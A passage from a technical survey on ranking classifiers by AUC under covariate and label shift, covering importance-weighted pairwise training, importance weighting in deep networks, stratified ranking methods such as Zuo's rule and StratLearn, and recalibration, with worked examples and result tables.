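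| dataset | weighted pairs | unweighted pairs, source cases | unweighted pairs, target cases | unweighted pairs, both | weighted single examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.804 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.793 | 0.716 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.881 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.504 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.528 |
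| epsilon (tabular) | 0.530 | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.490 |
| hospital readmission | 0.694 | 0.700 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.551 |

Weighted pairs were best, or not significantly worse than the best, on both tabular datasets and in all 12 combinations of image dataset and class share. No other method did this in more than seven of the 12 combinations. But the weights contributed little, because on each dataset some unweighted version came within about 0.01 of the weighted one or beat it. On house numbers, the large gain came from comparing positives with target cases, which needs no weights.

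Training on weighted pairs did not fail badly anywhere. Unweighted training on source cases did well on hospital readmissions and badly on house numbers, and unweighted training on target cases did the reverse. Someone without target labels would not know which unweighted method to choose.

The effect may be small partly because Kumagai and colleagues used relative weights with α = 0.5, which cannot exceed 2. In the three-value example, weights with that limit would not change the original order, even when applied to pairs. The last column is also weak evidence that pairs are better than single examples under misspecification, because that column's method makes no allowance for rare positives, which could explain its low AUCs even without the shift.

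Without a shift, weighted and unweighted pairs performed almost equally (0.927 for both on MNIST), so unnecessary weighting did little harm. On a larger set of food photographs, the average AUC was 0.588 with weights and 0.582 with unweighted source pairs.

### How much precision the pairs lose

Pair weights are products of single weights, so they vary more. In the three-value example, single weights range from 0.22 to 4.5 and pair weights from 0.05 to 20.25. The effective sample size is 53% for the positives and 34% for the negatives, so for pairs it is roughly 0.53 × 0.34, or 18%. A source sample of 1,000 has 390 positives and 610 negatives, which form 237,900 pairs. By this calculation, they are equivalent to about 42,000 equally weighted pairs.

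This is only a rule of thumb, because each positive appears in 610 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard decomposition of the variance for averages of this kind. One part comes from the choice of positives and shrinks in proportion to their number, and a second part comes from the choice of negatives and shrinks in proportion to theirs. Only the remainder, which comes from particular combinations of positives and negatives, shrinks in proportion to the number of pairs, and it is negligible with hundreds of cases in each class.

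For the original classifier, the target AUC estimated from 1,000 weighted source cases has a standard error of about 0.026, compared with about 0.016 for 1,000 labelled target cases. The weighted sample gives about the same precision as 400 labelled target cases, or 40% of its size, which is much higher than the 18% share of pairs. The share of pairs exaggerates the loss of precision, but it is a useful warning that a few pairs dominate the training loss. When positives are rare, the effective number of positives usually matters most. At 53%, 50 labelled positives would count as about 26.

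### When pairwise training stalls

Chen and colleagues show that pairwise training of a network can stall while many pairs are still badly misordered. The corrections from different pairs may nearly cancel, leaving only the random variation between small training batches to move the model. With B positives and B negatives in a batch, the variance of this movement is normally proportional to 1/B. In the worst case, the parts due to single positives and negatives vanish, and the variance falls to the order of 1/B². In a one-dimensional simulation, 76% of runs escaped from a poor region with noise of the 1/B kind and 3% with noise of the 1/B² kind.

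Training on single examples first gives pairwise training a better starting point. Chen and colleagues prove that the share of pairs in which the positive scores at least M below the negative is at most R/log(1 + e^(M/2)), where R is the sum of the two classes' average log losses. If R = 0.3, for example, at most about 14% of pairs are misordered by 4 or more. So this first phase removes many of the worst mistakes, even if it does not give the best order. They also found that starting from a pretrained model can make the first phase less necessary. Under covariate shift, one could train with weighted single examples and then switch to weighted pairs, though Chen and colleagues did not test any shift.

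They also recommend the squared hinge loss, which ignores pairs that are correctly ordered by a wide enough margin and has a larger gradient the more badly a pair is misordered. The sigmoid loss's gradient shrinks as the misordering gets worse, so a pair misordered by 5 gets about one fortieth of the gradient of a tied pair. But the squared hinge lacks the symmetry that allowed Kumagai and colleagues to train without labeled negatives, so it requires labels for both classes.

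### When a network separates the training data

Reweighting changes a straight-line model because the model has to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. A large network may make no errors on the training data. In the three-value example, every value of x occurs with both labels, so no model can separate positives from negatives. But when the inputs are thousands of pixels, almost every training case is unique, so a network can learn each label separately.

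Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with importance weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the importance weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had mostly disappeared. Networks trained with different importance weights agreed on 82% of test images, while networks with the same importance weights but different random starts agreed on 78%. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognize paraphrases.

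The cause is the shape of the log loss. An example's margin is its score, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. For a large margin m, the loss is about e⁻ᵐ, so multiplying the loss by 256 has the same effect as subtracting log 256, or about 5.5, from the margin. That shift matters when margins are around 5. But once a network separates the data, it can always lower the loss by scaling up all its scores, and the shift matters little when margins are around 500.

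Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear model trained in this way on separable data approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples, whatever the weights. The weights affect only how quickly the model gets there. The bound on the remaining distance shrinks as 1/log t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. If some of the data cannot be separated, the weights still determine the fit on that part.

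Byrd and Lipton's experiments provide little direct evidence about ranking. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, and in a well-specified model a class weight multiplies every case's odds by the same factor, which doesn't change their order. They also measured predicted labels and accuracy, as did the other network studies in this section except Kumagai and colleagues'. Accuracy can rise without any change in AUC if scores near the threshold move across it. Xu and colleagues' proof is more relevant because it allows a different weight for every example, as covariate shift requires.

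The same reasoning suggests that pair weights can lose their effect too, because the sigmoid loss also falls off exponentially once a positive scores well above a negative. Kumagai and colleagues stopped training early based on validation loss, which limits this problem.

### What restores the effect

Early stopping works because it ends training before the margins become very large. An L2 penalty adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, which keeps them from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that this penalty restored some of the importance weights' effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalize large parameters, did not restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on the L2 penalty because the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated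 to the shift.

A small later study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that importance weights have an effect mainly early in training. Weighting made little difference to accuracy in its three covariate-shift experiments, though the paper suggests that the datasets may have been unsuitable.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) changes the loss instead. For large margins m, the new loss falls off as a power of m, such as 1/m. Multiplying 1/m by a weight is like dividing the margin by that weight, and this matters just as much at a margin of 500 as at a margin of 5.

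Two training examples can show the difference. Suppose each example's margin depends on its own coefficient, the second example has a weight of 8, and we minimize the loss with the overall size of the coefficients fixed. With the loss e⁻ᵐ, the second margin is about 6.8 when the first is 5, about 52 when the first is 50, and about 502 when the first is 500. With the loss 1/m, the second margin is always twice the first.

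The ratio of the margins is 2 rather than 8 because it is the cube root of the weight. Wang and colleagues found the same relation in a model with two clusters, one for each class. When one class was τ times as common in training and both were equally common in the target, the best weight for the rarer class was about τ³, whereas the usual importance weight would be τ. Under their conditions, the error rate with weights of that size approaches zero in large samples, while the maximum-margin classifier's error rate stays at 1/8 or more if the imbalance is severe.

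In their experiments, the networks fitted every training label. The weighted power loss gave higher accuracy than the weighted log loss, by up to 9%, on cats and dogs with ten times as many cats in training and on photographs of people with blonde or dark hair. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 increased the gain. Early stopping improved both losses and narrowed the gap between them on the hair photographs. These experiments shifted the share of each class or of groups defined partly by class, so the cube rule may not carry over to covariate shift. Exaggerated weights would also reduce the effective sample size further.

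### Estimating weights while the network learns

The weights are also hard to estimate for images, because the ratio of two densities over thousands of pixels is practically impossible to learn directly. Comparing source and target on the features a trained network computes is much easier, but training that network properly requires the weights. In 2020, Fang and colleagues proposed *dynamic importance weighting* to get around this. For each batch, they estimate weights from the current network's features or losses and use them for the next update, so the weights improve as the features improve.

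Kumagai and colleagues use the same idea, with one network that computes features and two smaller networks that compute the scores and the weights from those features. They update the weights with the features held fixed, then the scores and features with the weights held fixed. If the second step could change the weights, it could reduce the loss to zero by setting them all to zero.

Compared with estimating all the weights before training, alternating raised the average AUC from 0.608 to 0.690 on house numbers and from 0.876 to 0.886 on CIFAR-10, but it did slightly worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The benefit seems greatest on images where good features are hard to learn.

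### Targets that lie outside the source

Dynamic weights still require overlap. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, relax this by using a small labelled sample from the target. They first train a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that the source features occupy, and use it to divide the target sample into cases inside and outside that region. The training loss is then

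(share inside) · (weighted source loss) + (share outside) · (average loss on the outside cases)

If the source in the three-value example contained only x = 0 and x = 1, weights alone would leave the target AUC at 0.422. The outside cases, those with x = 2, make up 45% of the target. With enough of them labelled, minimizing this loss gives the same line as training on the target, with an AUC of 0.578. With only 20 labelled, we would expect six positives, but nine or more would make the slope positive and restore the old ranking, even with unlimited source data. This happens in about 11% of samples.

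Fang and colleagues trained networks on source data that lacked part of the target. The MNIST source had only the digits 0 to 3. The source for a coloured version of MNIST had only red digits, while the target also had green and blue ones. The CIFAR-20 source had two of the five kinds of object in each category. The labelled target sample had two images per digit in both digit tasks and ten for each of the 100 kinds of object in CIFAR-20. The table gives accuracy on the target.

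| training method | MNIST | coloured MNIST | CIFAR-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| weighted source plus outside cases | 95.2% | 93.9% | 59.7% |
| dynamic weighting | 80.5% | 39.5% | 55.8% |
| source first, then the target sample | 88.3% | 80.4% | 42.8% |
| target sample only | 78.9% | 31.2% | 28.6% |

On both digit tasks, dynamic weighting did worse than training on the source and then on the labelled target sample. Dynamic weighting uses the target sample only to set weights, so it never learns the missing digits or colours. On CIFAR-20, a different method, which pulls together the features of source and target cases with the same label, reached 60.9%, slightly above Fang and colleagues' own method.

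The method needs a fairly accurate division into inside and outside cases. In an MNIST test with 20% of the training labels wrong, treating half of the outside cases as inside lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 89.0%. The method also uses the same few outside cases for training and validation, which Fang and colleagues warn can make performance on outside cases look better than it is.

### Weights from a learned representation

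Jiao and colleagues' latent-space weighting also computes weights from learned features, but it fixes the features after learning them and trains the final model on separate data. This method can discard information irrelevant to the label, whereas Fang and colleagues' earlier theory covered only features from which one could recover the original input.

If the final model uses only the representation, averaging the weights reduces the variance of the weighted loss by the average product of the squared loss and the variance of the original weights among cases with the same representation. Suppose two equally common kinds of case have the same representation but weights of 0.2 and 1.8. Averaging gives both a weight of 1, which raises the effective sample size from 61% to 100% of the actual sample size. Averaging also reduces the variation in pair weights, although Jiao and colleagues did not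 train on pairs.

Their experiments with office photographs suggest that the weights contributed little to the improvement. When the networks started from random parameters, latent-space weighting was 15 to 22 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training in four tests that each held out one set of photographs as the target. But their method was 68.9% accurate on this dataset with weights and 66.7% without them, so most of the advantage probably came from how they trained the representation. Where ordinary training did better with pretrained networks, the gap was 10 to 17 points.

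## Splitting the data into strata and ranking across them

In the three-value example, reweighting raised the target AUC to only 0.578, because no single slope can rank the middle value first. Splitting the cases into strata removes this limit, since each stratum gets its own model. Suppose one stratum contains x = 0 and the other contains x = 1 and x = 2. Logistic regression has two parameters, so in the second stratum it fits the true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 exactly. The x = 0 stratum needs only a constant, 0.2. Sorting all cases by these probabilities gives the order 1, 2, 0 and the best possible target AUC, 0.670.

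This needs no importance weights. The mix inside the larger stratum still shifts, from 82% of cases at x = 1 in the source to 50% in the target, but this shift does no harm because the model for that stratum is now well-specified.

The split solves the problem only if the scores are also comparable between strata. Suppose we balance each stratum before training so that half its cases are positive. The scores become 0.56 for x = 1, 0.26 for x = 2 and 0.50 for x = 0. The order within each stratum is still right, but x = 0 now ranks above x = 2, and the target AUC falls to 0.652.

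### Pairs within and between strata

The AUC is an average over positive-negative pairs, and we can sort these pairs by the strata they come from. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the formula for two groups. With any number of strata it is

AUC = Σ over g and h of (share of positives in g) · (share of negatives in h) · AUC(g, h)

where AUC(g, h) is the chance that a random positive from stratum g scores above a random negative from stratum h. The terms with g = h depend only on the order inside each stratum. The others depend on how scores compare between strata. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, call these cross-group terms xAUC and use them to compare how a score ranks different groups of people.

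Ranking well within every stratum does not guarantee ranking well overall. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that separates positives from negatives perfectly in each stratum but orders the strata by an arbitrary number. A positive and a negative from different strata are in the right order half the time. With K equally large strata, each half positive, the overall AUC is 1/2 + 1/(2K), which is 0.75 for two strata and 0.55 for ten.

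None of this matters to a team that ranks each stratum separately and gives each its own quota of alerts. Movahhedrad and colleagues point out that the average of the within-group AUCs is a suitable measure for that use.

### Two undersampled segments

Class balancing often makes scores from different strata incomparable. Suppose a card issuer has a low-risk segment with 0.5% positives and a high-risk segment with 5%. In each segment, the issuer randomly discards negatives until half of the remaining cases are positive, then trains a model on them. The low-risk segment has 199 negatives for every positive, so the issuer keeps one negative in 199, and the model's odds are 199 times too high. In the high-risk segment, the model's odds are 19 times too high.

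A raw score of 0.8 in the low-risk segment means odds of 4, so the real odds are 4/199 and the real probability is about 2%. A raw score of 0.5 in the high-risk segment means odds of 1, so the real odds are 1/19 and the real probability is about 5%. Sorting by raw score ranks the 2% case above the 5% case. The low-risk case would need a raw score of about 0.91 to be as risky as the high-risk one.

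For example, suppose the segments are equally large and each model gives only two scores. In both segments, 80% of positives and 20% of negatives get a score of 0.8, and the rest get 0.2.

| segment | raw score | real probability |
|---|---|---|
| high-risk | 0.8 | 17.4% |
| low-risk | 0.8 | 2.0% |
| high-risk | 0.2 | 1.3% |
| low-risk | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The AUC is 0.80 within each segment and also 0.80 overall if we sort by raw score. Sorting by the true probabilities raises the overall AUC to 0.87 without changing the order within either segment.

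Not every positive benefits. The chance that a high-risk positive outranks a low-risk negative rises from 0.80 to 0.96, but the chance that a low-risk positive outranks a high-risk negative falls from 0.80 to 0.64. If the segments were groups of patients instead of card transactions, the best overall ranking would more often rank sick people from the healthier group below healthy people from the sicker group.

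### Zuo's rule

Zuo derives the best order by choosing a separate score threshold for each stratum. Lowering the threshold slightly in stratum g, at score s, flags a thin slice of new cases. The ratio of positives to negatives in that slice is

r = h(s, g) · π(g) / (1 − π(g))

Here π(g) is the share of positives among the stratum's target cases, and h(s, g) is the density of the score s among the stratum's positives divided by its density among the stratum's negatives. This ratio is also the slope of the stratum's ROC curve at s, because flagging the cases with scores near s moves the curve up by their share of the stratum's positives and right by their share of its negatives.

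The exchange argument that proved that η(x) gives the best order also works for these slices. In the card example, a slice at 0.8 in the low-risk segment has 2.0 positives per 100 negatives, and a slice at 0.5 in the high-risk segment has 5.3. Flagging the second instead of the first therefore gains 3.3 positives per 100 negatives at the same false positive rate. The best set of flagged cases is therefore those with r above the same limit in every segment, which means ranking by r.

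The formula does not use the sizes of the strata, so the order would not change if high-risk transactions became ten times as common but were otherwise the same.

Zuo turns this into an algorithm for labelled data that resemble the target:

1. Train a classifier in each stratum, with any undersampling or class weighting.
2. Compute the stratum's true and false positive rates at each score.
3. Smooth the stratum's ROC curve and estimate its slope at every false positive rate.
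4. Divide the number of positives in the stratum's full data by the number of negatives, to get its odds.
5. For each new case, find the slope at its score and multiply it by the stratum's odds.
6. Sort all new cases by the result.

Undersampling in step 1 does no harm because it removes negatives at random, so the distribution of their scores and the slope stay the same. Step 4 restores the real share of positives by using the full data.

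### What the rule assumes

Zuo assumes that, within each stratum, the positives have the same distribution of inputs in the source and the target, and so do the negatives. The share of positives can change, so each stratum can have its own label shift. The label rule can then change by a different factor in each stratum, whereas under covariate shift it cannot change. However, Zuo's assumption rules out some covariate shifts, because the mix of inputs inside a stratum can change even when the label rule does not.

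This happens in the three-value example. In the stratum with x = 1 and x = 2, cases with x = 1 make up 90% of positives in the source and 67% in the target. If we combine slopes from the source with the stratum's target odds, r is 0.29 at x = 2, where the true odds are 0.43. This is only slightly above the r of 0.25 at x = 0, so the order is still correct. If the true probability at x = 0 were 0.25 instead of 0.2, r would be 0.33 there, and the rule would wrongly rank x = 0 above x = 2. Using the stratum's source odds would give the right order, because the source odds for each input are still correct under covariate shift and each score here belongs to only one input.

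The derivation also needs the slope to rise with the score, because thresholds only separate higher scores from lower ones and cannot reverse the order of two cases in the same stratum. Zuo's conditions do not ensure a rising slope. They require the slope to be continuous and to go from infinity at the lowest scores to zero at the highest, which is the opposite of what is needed when higher scores mean higher risk. Even with the limits swapped, the slope could still rise and fall in between.

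If the slope does go up and down, sorting by r changes the order inside a stratum, which can improve it. In the original three-value classifier, the slope in the source is 0.67 at x = 2, 2.35 at x = 1 and 0.39 at x = 0, so sorting by r gives the right order even with all cases in one stratum. But with few positives, an estimated slope also goes up and down by chance, and then sorting by r spoils a correct order.

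A more cautious option is to keep each stratum's order and choose only how to merge the lists. *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (2020) merges two groups' lists this way to balance AUC against fairness between the groups. The method does not need the scores.

### How the rule relates to calibration

By Bayes' theorem, r, the stratum's odds multiplied by the ratio of densities at a score, equals the odds of being positive given the score and the stratum. A score is calibrated within a stratum if it equals the share of positives among the stratum's examples with that score. With unlimited data, sorting by probabilities calibrated within each stratum gives the same order as sorting by r.

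Zuo rewrites r in this form but still treats calibration within strata as a competing method that works best when the calibrated probabilities equal the true class probabilities. This condition is stronger than necessary, because a calibrated probability only has to be right on average among cases with the same score and stratum, and r depends on the same average. With limited data, the two methods smooth differently, because calibration estimates the probabilities directly while the other method estimates the slope of a curve.

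Replacing each score with its percentile within its stratum also puts strata on a common scale, but it isn't equivalent. Movahhedrad and colleagues tried it with 35 scores meant to detect wrong answers, using 11,019 answers that a language model gave to questions from four tasks. In 239 comparisons, one score had a higher AUC than the other within every task, but in 66 of these the other score would have a higher overall AUC under some mix of the tasks. None of these reversals remained after they converted the scores to percentiles within each task.

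Ranking by percentile within each stratum puts the same fraction of every stratum near the top, regardless of the stratum's risk. For the two card segments, the AUC would be about 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the best order. Movahhedrad and colleagues warn that this kind of alignment can discard useful information about a group's risk.

### The fraud experiments

Zuo tested the rule on 284,807 card transactions that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. Only 492 were frauds. Zuo used the first 49% of the period for training, the next 21% for tuning and the last 30% for testing. Zuo split the transactions into two strata by whether V12, one of the 28 input features, was positive, and trained a separate model on each.

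The models were boosted trees, a support vector machine and a penalized logistic regression. Zuo combined each with class weighting, undersampling or SMOTE, which creates artificial positives between real ones. The slopes came from the ROC curves on the tuning data. The table gives test AUCs averaged over 50 repetitions, first for the raw scores and then for the re-ranked ones.

| model | class weighting | undersampling | SMOTE |
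|---|---|---|---|
| boosted trees | 0.863 → 0.898 | 0.845 → 0.871 | 0.862 → 0.904 |
| support vector machine | 0.894 → 0.925 | 0.830 → 0.925 | 0.887 → 0.933 |
| logistic regression | 0.804 → 0.892 | 0.772 → 0.869 | 0.789 → 0.884 |

Re-ranking helped in all nine combinations, by 0.026 to 0.097. This is good evidence that raw scores from separately trained models are not comparable. It is much weaker evidence for the slope rule, because Zuo compared the rule only with raw scores. Zuo names calibration within strata and importance weighting as the usual alternatives and promises a comparison, but the table includes neither. The table also lacks a single model trained on all the transactions, so we can't tell whether splitting the data and re-ranking was better than not splitting it.

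The slopes must have been noisy, because the tuning data contained only about 100 frauds across the two strata, assuming frauds were spread evenly over time. Zuo also retrained the final models on the combined training and tuning data, so the slopes came from slightly different models than the test scores did. The rule did well despite both problems, perhaps because most of the gain came from the odds, which are much easier to estimate than the slopes.

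### Choosing strata from the inputs

When a dataset has no natural segments, Zuo suggests pooling the source and target inputs and computing their first principal component, the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most from case to case. The strata are formed by cutting this sum at one or more values. They are useful if their shares of the data differ between source and target and if the share of positives differs from stratum to stratum. Zuo recommends checking both conditions before going further.

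The check is necessary because the first principal component reflects neither the shift nor the labels. Suppose the three-value example had a second input with a much larger spread than x but no relation to x, the label or the shift. Unless we rescale the inputs, the first principal component will follow the new input almost entirely. Each stratum will then contain x = 0, 1 and 2 in the original proportions, each model will learn the original slope of 0.77, and the target AUC will stay at 0.422.

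In a second experiment, Zuo split the fraud data by the sign of the first principal component, trained a model on each half without any class balancing and ranked the cases by r. The ROC curves were better than those of a single model trained on all the data, most clearly for the support vector machine. But two models can fit a more complicated pattern than one, so the improvement might have nothing to do with a shift. All the data also came from the same two days, so the inputs had little time to change.

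### Strata with equal propensity scores

In *Stratified Learning*, Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021) choose strata to remove covariate shift. Their method, StratLearn, groups cases by propensity score, the probability that a case from the pooled data belongs to the source, given its input. They prove that inputs and labels have the same joint distribution in the source and the target among cases with the same propensity score.

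In a group of inputs with the same propensity score, every input also has the same importance weight. The shift changes their frequencies by the same factor, so their mix and label probabilities stay the same. Training a misspecified model on the group's source cases therefore fits it to the group's target mix without weights.

When the samples are the same size, the propensity scores in the three-value example are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18 at x = 0, 1 and 2. Each value becomes its own stratum, and ranking the strata by their share of positives gives the right order.

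With many inputs, few cases have exactly the same propensity score, so Autenrieth and colleagues divide the pooled cases into five equally large strata. They cite William Cochran's 1968 result that five groups remove at least 90% of the bias for many continuous distributions. Cochran was studying how to adjust observational studies, so his figure may not apply to rankings.

Grouping is less sensitive than weighting to errors in the propensity scores. If an estimate changes from 0.01 to 0.005, the importance weight doubles, but the case probably stays in the same stratum. But some shift remains within each stratum because its propensity scores are similar, not equal.

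We can check for this remaining shift without target labels. Within each stratum, the source and target cases should have nearly the same average for every input and get similar predictions from the same model. Different predictions are a more serious warning than different averages, because they mean that inputs relevant to the label are still out of balance. However, predictions can also differ only because the model has overfitted the source cases.

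### Finding supernovae

Autenrieth and colleagues tested StratLearn on recognizing type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that astronomers use to measure distances. Confirming a supernova's type requires measuring its spectrum, which takes a lot of telescope time, so the labelled examples are mostly bright and nearby. *Photometric classification of supernovae detected by the Zwicky Transient Facility* (2026) describes these small, biased samples as a persistent problem. Some classifiers fill the gaps with synthetic examples generated from the real ones.

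The test used 21,318 simulated supernovae, of which 1,102 had labels. Type Ia made up 51% of the labelled source and 23% of the target. Each supernova had 102 input features, and the classifier was a random forest.

| training method | target AUC |
|---|---|
| no correction | 0.902 |
| importance weights from propensity scores | 0.921 |
| importance weights from nearest neighbours | 0.923 |
| StratLearn | 0.958 |
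| 1,102 labelled examples drawn at random from the target | 0.972 |

The shift lowered AUC by 0.070 compared with training on representative data. Weighting recovered about 30% of that loss and StratLearn 80%. StratLearn also did better than an earlier method that reached an AUC of 0.94 using synthetic examples and some target labels.

The composition of the strata makes this success harder to explain.

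| stratum | labelled source cases | type Ia among them | target cases | type Ia among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 958 | 54% | 3,306 | 54% |
| 2 | 120 | 23% | 4,144 | 22% |
| 3 to 5 | 24 | 50% | 12,766 | 14% |

Strata 3 to 5 contained 63% of the target but only 24 labelled cases, too few to train three models. Autenrieth and colleagues therefore merged these cases with those in stratum 2 and trained two random forests, one on 958 cases and the other on 144. The forest trained on 144 cases scored 84% of the target.

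The proposition about equal propensity scores can't explain the result, because the merged group still had a large shift between source and target. Strata 3 to 5 supplied 17% of its source cases and 75% of its target cases. Half of the 24 source cases were also type Ia, compared with 14% of the target cases, and the small sample alone is unlikely to explain that difference.

A simpler explanation is that leaving out the 958 bright supernovae helped the forest learn to classify the faint ones. Autenrieth and colleagues similarly credit the method's success to using only the source cases most like the target cases being classified. We could test this by training a forest on the 144 cases alone and using it to classify the whole target. If it also reached about 0.958, stratification would matter mainly as a way to select training data.

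### Comparing scores from separate forests

StratLearn has no step like Zuo's for making scores comparable between strata. Autenrieth and colleagues pool the forests' probability estimates without adjusting them. We calculate from the table that about 42% of the target's positive-negative pairs have one case in stratum 1 and one in the merged group, so ranking them means comparing scores from different forests.

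The overall AUC was 0.958, so the average AUC over the mixed pairs must have been at least 0.90, even if both forests had ranked their own cases perfectly. The two forests' scores were therefore fairly comparable here. One reason may be that nobody had balanced the classes, so each forest learned from the real share of positives in its source stratum.

That will not hold for every classifier. Support vector machines often give scores that are not probabilities, and undersampling each stratum would create the same problem as in the card example. Anyone using StratLearn for ranking should therefore calibrate the scores within each stratum before pooling them.

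### When strata fail

A stratum can have no source cases. In an earlier version of the supernova data, the five strata had 996, 210, 9, 2 and 0 labelled source cases, and the last stratum had 3,466 target cases. Merging strata gave an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.981 from representative training data and 0.942 from the best weighting methods. But the forest was extrapolating to supernovae unlike any in its training data, and no one could have confirmed in advance from the labelled data that this would work. The simulation that produced these data also had a bug that made classification easier.

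Extrapolation was less successful in a test on wine. Autenrieth and colleagues predicted quality scores for 1,599 red wines from 4,898 labelled white wines. Only one stratum contained both colours, and 81% of the red wines were in a stratum without any white wine. Using StratLearn, they trained a linear regression on the 999 white wines in the shared stratum and applied it to all the red wines. The mean squared error was 0.715, compared with 1.024 for no correction and 0.660 for weights based on propensity scores. Three other weighting methods did much worse than no correction, with errors from 2.4 to 4.0. The test was deliberately difficult. Colour affects quality but was not an input to the model, so this was not a pure covariate shift.

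A propensity model that leaves out important inputs produces strata that look sensible but are unbalanced. The earlier supernova method estimated propensity scores from only brightness and redshift, a measure of distance. In its second stratum, 82% of source cases were type Ia, compared with 24% of target cases. StratLearn used all 102 features, and in its second stratum the shares were 23% for source cases and 22% for target cases. The check on predictions would have revealed the earlier method's problem without target labels. In that method's second stratum, its forest classified 82% of source cases as type Ia, but 53% of target cases.

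Some shift can remain within a stratum even when every stratum has plenty of data. *StratLearn-z* (Moretti, Autenrieth and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to estimating the redshifts of simulated galaxies, with 20,000 labelled source galaxies. Under the strongest shift, the stratum least like the source had 513 source galaxies and about 16,000 target galaxies. The two groups had close but unequal average redshifts, 1.41 for the source and 1.53 for the target.

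StratLearn's typical error in that study rose from 0.058 without a shift to 0.082 under the strongest one, while the error of a competing method without strata rose from 0.084 to 0.153. Moretti and colleagues attribute StratLearn's lower error without a shift to better estimators. Only its smaller rise in error is evidence that the strata help, and that could also partly reflect the different estimators.

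### When the share of positives changes within groups

Zuo's algorithm takes each stratum's odds from labelled data that resemble the target. Cheng and colleagues estimate the change in these odds without target labels. Their group-label shift assumption is the same as Zuo's, with strata defined by group features such as age.

In the low-risk card segment, 80% of positives and 20% of negatives get a score of 0.8. In the source, 20.3% of the segment's cases get this score. If the figure in the target is 26% and the score distributions within each class are unchanged, the share of positives π must satisfy 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.26, so π has risen from 0.5% to 10%. A score of 0.8 in this segment now means a 31% chance of being positive, so these cases should move above the high-risk segment's best cases, which have a 17% chance.

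Under covariate shift, the same 26% means that high-scoring inputs have become more common, but each is as risky as before. An input scoring 0.8 still has a 2% chance of being positive, the share of positives is only 0.6%, and the order should not change. Unlabelled data is not enough to tell which assumption is right, so we need a few labels from the target. Among 30 target cases with this score, we would expect about nine positives under group-label shift and fewer than one under covariate shift.

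Cheng and colleagues handle many inputs by modelling how much more common each combination of group and label becomes. The ratio of target to source density is exp(α_y + β_y · x₁), where x₁ contains the group features and each label y has its own α and β. They first fit the label probabilities on the source, then choose the α and β values that best explain how the unlabelled target inputs differ from the source inputs. The corrected log odds for a case are

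target log odds = source log odds + (α₁ − α₀) + (β₁ − β₀) · x₁

so every case in a group gets the same adjustment. The order within each group stays the same, and only the order between groups changes, as Zuo intended.

They tested this on composite photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the source, 95% of the waterbirds had a water background and 95% of the landbirds a land background. A classifier trained on the source therefore relies on the background, which doesn't help in the target because the background there was unrelated to the type of bird.

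| method | target AUC | its own estimate of that AUC |
|---|---|---|
| no correction | 0.786 | 0.932 |
| weighting the source by group and label | 0.925 | 0.847 |
| adjusting the log odds by group | 0.930 | 0.897 |
| training on target labels | 0.963 | 0.945 |

Both corrections recovered most of the loss, and the difference between them was small. The uncorrected classifier was the worst of the four, but its estimated AUC was higher than that of either corrected one, so anyone choosing between the methods by estimated AUC would have kept it.

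With two backgrounds and two types of bird, the four parameters can describe any change in the groups. With a continuous group feature such as age, the formula allows only linear changes in the log of the density ratio, and a different pattern would bias the adjustment. If every case in a group had the same chance of being positive, the unlabelled inputs would not reveal a change in the group's share of positives.

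*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) also lets the share of positives change with another variable, and tests its method on hospital records with gender as that variable. In one setting for chronic lung disease, the method's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives) was 0.704, compared with 0.511 without correction and at most 0.579 for four other corrections. Part of this gain may come from a better threshold rather than a better ranking.

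## Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration leaves the trained classifier unchanged and transforms its scores to match observed frequencies. Most methods keep the order of the scores, so they can correct the probabilities but not the ranking. Zuo points out that these methods assume the order is already good.

*Platt scaling*, a typical example, replaces a score s with 1/(1 + exp(−(as + b))) and chooses a and b by maximum likelihood on labelled cases. If a is positive, this transformation is strictly increasing, so it leaves the AUC unchanged.

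In the three-value example, the classifier's probabilities average 0.52 in the target, where only 42.5% of cases are positive. With s as the log odds, a = 1 and b = −0.395, the probabilities at x = 0, 1 and 2 fall from 0.28, 0.45 and 0.64 to 0.20, 0.36 and 0.54, and their average matches the 42.5% positive rate. But x = 2 still ranks first, and the AUC is still 0.422.

If we fit both a and b to target labels, a is about −0.42, which reverses the ranking and raises the AUC to 0.578. The result is the same line we got by refitting the model to the target, because the log odds are linear in x.

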